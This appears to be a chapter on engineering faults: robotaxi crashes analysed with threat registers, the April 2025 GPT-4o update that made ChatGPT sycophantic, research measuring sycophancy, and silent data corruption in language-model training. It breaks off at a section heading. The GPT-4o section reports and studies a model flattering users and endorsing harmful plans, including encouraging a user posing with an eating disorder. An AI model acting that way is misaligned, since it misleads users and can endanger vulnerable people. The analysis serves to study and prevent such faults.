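The speed-sign car accelerated before the end of the village because its design lacked a requirement, not because a part broke. Such design faults have also contributed to real accidents and traffic offences involving robotaxis, which are cars built to carry passengers without a human driver. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Cruise car dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco in October 2023, and in 2025 Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In all three cases, the cars followed a rule that their designers had chosen but that did not cover the situation.

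### An Uber test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

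After detecting an object, the system labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label and from the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had been. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of following that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history.

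The table follows the woman's changing labels and marks each entry by its place in the chain from fault to failure.

| Seconds before impact | Label and predicted path | What the car or operator did | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | Operator looks down | Failure of the human safeguard |
| 5.6 | Vehicle; not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph | Error |
| 5.2 | Unknown object; standing still | Car continues | Error |
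| 4.2 | Vehicle; standing still | Car continues | Error |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; driving along the next lane | Car continues | Error |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object; standing still after each switch | Car continues | Error |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; standing still | Car continues | Error |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; riding along the next lane | Car continues | Error |
| 1.5 | Unknown object; standing still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round it | Error |
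| 1.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Car can no longer steer round it and holds back its brakes for one second | Failure |
| 0.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually, at 40.5 mph | Failure |
| 0.02 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph | Safeguard acts too late |

The failure to slow down for a person in the road has no clear starting point. In the table, it starts when the system had predicted a collision and still did not brake. The car had lost a little speed before then, but it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not for the woman.

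The design faults behind these errors were in place before the trip began. Uber's designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians. The system could still have predicted such a crossing from the woman's movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian for some time, but it never gave her that label. A separate design fault was that the system discarded an object's tracking history when it changed the object's label. The woman walked across the road for more than five seconds, but after each new label the system treated her as an object that had just appeared.

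A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car could have stopped before reaching her, within Uber's braking limits, if the system had predicted her path correctly even as late as 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the label changed to "bicycle". The car was then about 50 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have covered about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped, a total of 42 metres.

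By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and another design decision took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder or more sudden braking than those limits allowed. In an emergency, the system held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for a way around it, or while the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second had passed, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. The system was not required to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent.

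Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. Even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, the collision speed would have dropped only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the braking built up slowly. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the speed would have been about 23 mph by the same calculation, which is still dangerous but much less likely to kill.

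The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash, its brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This result is probably too favourable, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed the brake's pedestrian function was designed for. The conflict between the systems was real, but Uber had solved it by the time it resumed testing nine months later, by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority.

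Because the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off and the self-driving system's braking was restricted, safety in an emergency depended on the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person. Uber said a new tablet had made recording simpler and the change allowed it to run more cars. In Tempe, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber said managers checked camera recordings of operators at random, but it conceded that these checks were infrequent and that it could not document how often they took place.

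The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Although the operator's inattention was a failure, there was also a design fault, because several design decisions relied on her attention without a working check. For a threat model, that fault matters more than the order of causes.

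### A Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors, which owned Cruise, commissioned an analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. The car's sensors detected the first collision, one car length ahead in the next lane, and the car slowed marginally a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian.

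Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and then pulled over with the woman between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely, though she survived. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Because of these three errors, it kept moving instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent added that a human driver would have done better.

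Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety function. It takes a damaged car out of the traffic, where another vehicle might run into it. The danger arises only in particular circumstances, which makes the manoeuvre well suited to STPA. The unsafe control action is:

*The car pulls over after a collision while a person is beneath it, or while it does not know where the person is.*

The action belongs to the "wrongly given" type, like braking for a sign on the slip road. Stating the opposite gives the missing requirement that, after a collision that may have involved a person, the car must stay still until someone or something has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it.

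The second half of the unsafe action, about not knowing, matters more than the first. A rule that only forbids moving with a person underneath would not have helped in San Francisco, because the car had not correctly located the woman or the point of contact. Cruise's engineers could have tried to correct each of the three errors, but a car that has just hit something may have damaged sensors and is likely to make other errors. A rule that keeps the car still when in doubt requires much less of the sensors. The car would have needed to register only that it might have hit a person, and according to Fortune, it had already stopped because it had detected one.

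Under such a rule, the car will sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone, and a stationary car can cause another crash. But a blocked lane is easier to put right than harm to a person under a moving car, so the car should stay stopped unless there is evidence that moving is safe.

Cruise's account of the accident was also incomplete at first. Fortune reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not disclose the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of a later review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole manoeuvre at meetings with officials on 3 October, but did not mention the dragging. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. The omission still limited what others could learn, because a regulator or a competitor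 would need to know about the dragging to check other cars for the same behaviour.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that folds out from its side. On 10 December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped, or began to stop, for such buses and then drove on too early. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had already installed.

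Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars had a function that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, under a rule meant to protect children getting on and off, the software could classify the car as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle and move it on.

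According to Waymo, the function had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it more often classified a waiting car as an obstruction. On this account, the missing order of priority between the two rules was a dormant fault, and a change in a different part of the software activated it. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

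Some evidence does not fit this account neatly. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a count that starts months before the release that Waymo blames. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter about the updates. Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, which weakens that complaint, but violations also continued after the December recall.

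The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

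The rule about obstructing buses does not appear in that account, and correcting it would not necessarily have prevented the incident. The car had already taken the safe action, but it had no safeguard against a wrong answer, so a single mistaken word was enough to reverse that action. Waymo might, for instance, have required a second opinion before a car leaves a stopped bus, or made the car wait until the bus moved. It is still not known why the assistant answered wrongly, and the probable cause of the Austin incidents in general is also undetermined. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

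NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. In November 2026 it moved to a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, puts the number of cars at 2,895 and adds that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and the later incidents may have had several causes, including mistakes by remote assistants.

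Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Its reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true, since NHTSA's comparison covers the whole period after 17 November 2025. The lack of citations is also weak evidence that violations have stopped, because someone has to record an offence and issue a ticket, and schools are closed for part of those months. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus, outsiders can't calculate how often the cars fail or whether the rate has dropped.

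### Whether an analyst could have written the rows

The register rows below use only what an analyst could have known before each event. Waymo has two rows because the recall and the incident of 12 January involve different threats.

| Threat, and the assumption it breaks | Class; how an analyst finds it | Path from trigger to failure | Reliability; safety | Safeguard, and what could defeat it | Severity; likelihood |
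|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: no rule for people crossing away from a crosswalk; people cross only at crosswalks | Design fault; comparison of the assumptions with operators' experience | A person walks across the road, the system predicts no crossing and the car does not slow down | Fails for an ordinary kind of pedestrian; collision at up to 45 mph | Operator and the Volvo's brake; useless if one looks away and the other is off | Possibly fatal; operators meet such people routinely |
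| Cruise: car pulls over after hitting a person; it knows where the person is | Design fault; STPA | The car loses track of the person, stops, then moves again | Small, since collisions are rare; the car drags or crushes someone | Stand still until a human has checked; fails if the car does not register the collision | Possibly fatal; rare, rate unknown |
| Waymo: clearing the way for a bus can outrank staying stopped for it; the car is never in the way of a bus it must stop for | Design fault; comparison of rules that conflict | The software judges the waiting car an obstruction and moves it on | Some illegal passes in every city with school buses; the car hits a child | Fixed priority for staying stopped; fails if the car misses the signals | Possibly fatal; unknown until tests with buses |
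| Waymo: a remote assistant gives a wrong answer; people always read the scene correctly | Design fault; FMEA with people as parts | The car stops, asks, receives "No" and drives on | Fails as often as assistants err; the car hits a child | Second assistant; fails if both see the same poor image | Possibly fatal; measurable with recorded scenes |

An analyst at Uber could certainly have written the first row. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and had them practise with motorised dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber's training staff knew about the risk, but the car's design did not account for it. The NTSB called the risk "anticipated" and faulted Uber for not managing it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include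 crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

The loss of tracking history would have been harder to find. An analyst would have had to ask what happens to a prediction when an object's label changes several times in a few seconds, and someone who knew only the list of requirements would have had no reason to ask. A practical way to find this fault is fault injection, in which testers replay a recorded crossing, change the label at random, and check whether the predicted path still leads across the road.

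To write the Cruise row, an analyst needed only to assume that the car would one day hit a person, as any company with cars in a city must, and then ask whether each action the car might take afterwards could make matters worse. One obvious possibility is that the person may end up under the car. The row doesn't depend on foreseeing that a second driver would throw a woman into the car's path, or on foreseeing the exact combination of three errors, which was not obvious.

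The rule about obstructing buses is a closer case. Waymo's recall report lists school buses among the vehicles that the function was meant to help, so anyone who compared that function with the law on stopped buses could have seen the conflict. But a car with 100 driving rules has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare. An analyst could check only the pairs in which one rule requires the car to stay still and the other requires it to move, starting with those that involve children. Probably nobody could have predicted that a release in August 2025 would activate the conflict, which is a reason to repeat the tests with school buses after every software change, even one that seems unrelated.

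For the last row, the analyst only needed to treat the remote assistant as a part that can fail. Waymo could also have measured the likelihood of this failure in advance by showing assistants recorded scenes with school buses and counting the wrong answers.

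## A training reward that favoured flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users. The design fault was in the training objective, not in a rule written by engineers as with the robotaxis. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with users, praises them or takes their side when the facts don't justify it.

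### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

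OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account, published on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or the contribution of each change.

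The update's sycophancy was a design fault. Training increased the reward that the developers had chosen, but that reward conflicted with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. The fault would be technical if the Model Spec were taken as the design, since the update did not follow it, but OpenAI reported no bug in its training software.

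### How a reward can favour flattery

Developers cannot write down the best answer to every question, so they use a reward as a substitute. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

A thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer at the time. The answers users like are often good, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who asks about a weak business plan may prefer praise to the criticism that would save their money, and they rate the answer long before the business fails. When approval and quality differ, training favours whichever one the reward measures. The same thing happens when an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in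 its test environment.

Suppose r1 scores an answer's accuracy and usefulness, r2 scores how much users will like it, and w is the weight on the second score. The total reward is

R = r1 + w·r2.

The numbers below are invented.

| Answer to the business plan | r1 | r2 | R if w = 0.2 | R if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

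The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.3w, which happens once w exceeds one third. Suppose w starts at zero and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to it. Each change passes its own test, because the honest answer still scores higher when w is 0.2, but together they raise w to 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher. This may be close to what happened at OpenAI, which tests many adjustments separately before combining them.

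A small difference in reward can change behaviour a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that seeks a high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(β·R),

where β is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose the model can give only the two answers above and flatters 10% of the time before training. With w = 0.4 and β = 30, it will flatter 27% of the time afterwards, and with β = 100, 86%. With w = 0.2 and β = 30, the rate drops to 1%. The same training procedure therefore suppresses flattery or spreads it, depending on which answer has the higher reward.

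Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common for those questions and rarer for the others. The researchers did not have OpenAI's reward signals, so their results support the company's explanation but do not confirm it.

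They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but it would apply to thumbs ratings, which usually come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Others doubt that user preferences are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to predict text and imitate sample answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models are small, with three to eight billion parameters, and their developers used different training recipes from OpenAI's. The result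 is compatible with OpenAI's account, which explains why one update was worse than its predecessor. But it suggests that the rollback removed the increase and left an underlying tendency in place.

### Why the release checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to talk to the model, checks its safety, and tries it on a small number of users. For this update, the automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

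None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and did not cover cases where the model encouraged a sincere user's bad plan.

Naveed and Fain (2026) show in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* how easily such checks can miss sycophancy. They created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by giving it different instructions. All of them scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test, so a developer who ran only that test would have found them about equally good. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, while the most sycophantic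 version did so only 8.7% of the time.

A user trial could have favoured the wrong version. In the same study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the model without special instructions, although that model had kept only 59.6% of its answers correct under pressure.

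OpenAI's trials also use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The added reward and the trial therefore both relied on the assumption that users approve of what is good for them. If that assumption fails, training produces flattery, and flattery counts as an improvement in the trial. This is a common-cause failure, like that of the second mole-checking model, which learned from the same labels as the first.

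After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. An analyst could have recommended the first measure before April 2025. Earlier research, which Shapira and colleagues cite, had already found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. The register row would have read:

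| Column | Entry for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Threat | The weight on user approval is high enough to reward flattery |
| Class and point of entry | Design fault; training objective |
| Assumption it breaks | Users approve of answers that serve them well |
| Trigger | A user states a false belief, shows weak work or describes a harmful plan |
| Error | The model gives agreement a higher probability than correction |
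| Failure, and any signal of it | ChatGPT endorses the belief, work or plan; approval ratings rise |
| Consequence for reliability | Unreliable advice whenever users reveal what they hope to hear |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | A person in crisis acts on the endorsement; possible self-harm or harm to others |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Main reward signal and user trial; too much trust in approval defeats both |
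| Severity and likelihood | Possibly fatal; unknown until someone counts such conversations |

### What flattery does to advice

The update exposed every ChatGPT user who received it to the same fault. People who ask for advice often reveal which answer they hope for, and a sycophantic model is least reliable when that answer is wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, side with users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models approved of the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on average. In one case recounted by The Decoder, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park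 without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute or discussed one from their own lives, and received answers that endorsed or criticised their conduct. The table compares the two groups.

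| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the answer attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the second effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed the effects on participants' judgement, so labelling an answer as AI-written is unlikely to protect anyone. Participants still rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would return.

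The design probably overstates the effect of flattery. It had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers tried neutral answers, but people often took them as approval. They also measured intentions straight after one conversation. Nobody knows how many participants later apologised, or how months of such advice would affect them.

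### When agreement becomes dangerous

A bias towards flattery can lead a user to lose money on a weak business plan, and it can endanger someone who is suicidal or has lost touch with reality. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns about the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and ChatGPT gave it.

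Even rare situations matter when a model has a very large number of users. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them asked for advice during a crisis in a given week (an invented rate), that would be 5,000 people. A fault in the shared model would affect all of them at once, while a bad human adviser reaches only a few clients.

The evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before April. Its author believes the update made this much worse but does not know how often it happens. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because everyone in the analysis had already been harmed,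 the logs cannot show how often flattery leads to harm or whether it caused the harm in these cases. Yang and colleagues mention deaths that led to lawsuits against OpenAI but do not link them to this update.

### Results on newer models

The 11 models in the study by Cheng and colleagues are no longer new, since an October 2025 version of the paper already reported results for 11 models (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Sycophancy still appears in tests from 2026, but the results differ on which models are worst.

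*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 500 conversations in which a simulated user applies pressure over five messages. The researchers tested eight widely used models and found that they tended to yield to the user under sustained pressure. This does not show how often the models would yield in ordinary use, because the test is harder. The researchers drafted two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed. An otherwise sound answer also fails if it contains a single bad clause.

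*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 17 models reversed their stance at rates ranging from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller and older model. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rates how strongly ten models validate users in personal and work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest.

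The two Gemini models differ, and they were tested for different behaviours. A model may keep its position when a user argues with it, yet still overpraise everyone who describes a quarrel. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that their mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often, in 94.3% of answers, but the strong version accepted users' assumptions more often, in 72% of answers compared with 59%. A developer who tests for only one form of sycophancy before release may therefore miss another.

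### Warmth, flattery and what users want

It is not obvious that developers should overrule users who like agreement. People go to friends for comfort too, and OpenAI conceded that one default personality cannot suit 500 million people and proposed letting users choose between several. Flattery may also do little damage in some tasks. Naveed and Fain had 198 people improve emails with help from the different versions and found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

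However, approval ratings are weak evidence that users want flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have not chosen to be flattered. The two versions that Naveed and Fain told to be sycophantic also got no better ratings than the model without special instructions. The accuracy-first version may have scored badly because it disagreed or because it sounded cold, and the study cannot separate the two.

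That distinction affects what requirement a developer should write. "Do not flatter" is as loose as "detect a pedestrian". Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made their answers colder. In their example, a man believes the earth is flat and says his peers have just humiliated him for it. A good answer tells him the earth is round and acknowledges the humiliation. *FIGS* scores the two separately.

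Some of its rules are precise enough to use as requirements. The model must keep a well-grounded position when a user insists, pleads or claims authority without adding evidence, but must change it when the user supplies good evidence. Another rule requires praise to be in proportion to what the user has done, which is harder to test because someone first has to judge the work. Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT*, an earlier benchmark used by both Yang and colleagues and Naveed and Fain, treats emotional validation as a sign of it, so it could penalise the sympathetic half of the answer to the flat-earther, while *FIGS* would penalise an answer without that half.

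## Hardware faults that corrupt language-model training unnoticed

GPT-4o learned to flatter because its developers chose a poor reward. Training can also go wrong when the reward is sound but a chip miscalculates. If the hardware doesn't signal an error, engineers call the result silent data corruption. The chip's defect is a technical fault, and the wrong number it produces may disappear in the next calculation or alter the finished model.

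### Why a chip can be wrong without an alarm

Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault is a single disturbance of a healthy chip, for example when a particle from space flips a bit. A permanent fault is lasting damage, such as a connection that always carries a 1 regardless of the input. An intermittent fault usually comes from lasting damage too, but causes errors only under some conditions, such as high temperature, low voltage or particular input numbers. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting damage to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear.

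Computer memory stores extra check bits with each value, which usually allow it to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that these bits do not cover errors made during a calculation. If an arithmetic unit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory stores 13 with matching check bits, so the error goes undetected.

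*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found no warning signs in their clock speeds, temperatures or error counters, which looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

### What one flipped bit does

Many developers train language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. With s for the sign bit, E for the exponent read as a whole number and F for the fraction read as a whole number, an ordinary bf16 value is

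(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

For 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and F is 0. The effect of one flipped bit depends on its position:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for bit flips in the exponent. If the exponent's bits are numbered from 0 to 7, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount, as long as the result stays finite. Flipping the highest bit therefore changes a value by a factor of 2¹²⁸. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn during training, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the model's performance.

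### From one chip to every copy of the model

In large training runs, many GPUs or groups of GPUs each hold an identical copy of the model, and each copy processes different text. In the forward pass, each copy predicts its text, and software calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, each copy calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same update.

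Suppose 1,000 GPUs each calculate a gradient of 0.001 for one weight, and a flipped bit on one of them multiplies its gradient by 256. The average rises from 0.001 to about 0.00126, and every copy of the model receives it. The copies remain identical, so comparing their weights does not reveal the error. Altenbernd and colleagues make this objection to an earlier proposal to find faulty machines by comparing checksums of the weights.

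If the highest exponent bit flips instead, the faulty gradient entry becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁵, and dividing by 1,000 makes little difference. Developers usually limit extreme gradients by clipping, which multiplies the whole gradient by τ/‖G‖ if its length, ‖G‖, exceeds a limit τ. To find the length, software squares every entry, but the square of the faulty entry is too large for the usual 32-bit format. The computed length is therefore infinity, so the multiplier is zero and the work of all 1,000 GPUs in that step is lost. The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, then continues in the direction of earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues saw clipping fail in this way on a single GPU but did not test it on a cluster.

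### How often it happens

Two reports from 2023 and 2024 gave the first figures for silent data corruption in large language model training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that a silent corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

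*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study from ByteDance, covers more computing. It reports 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours is not directly comparable with Meta's one interruption per 3.5 million, because Meta counted interruptions and only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. ByteDance recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

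Testing hardware before use finds only some defects. Zheng and colleagues found that 25% of faults appeared before deployment and 40% about a year afterwards, which suggests ageing. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed an earlier screening, so they were unusually hard to detect. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

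### Fifteen defective machines

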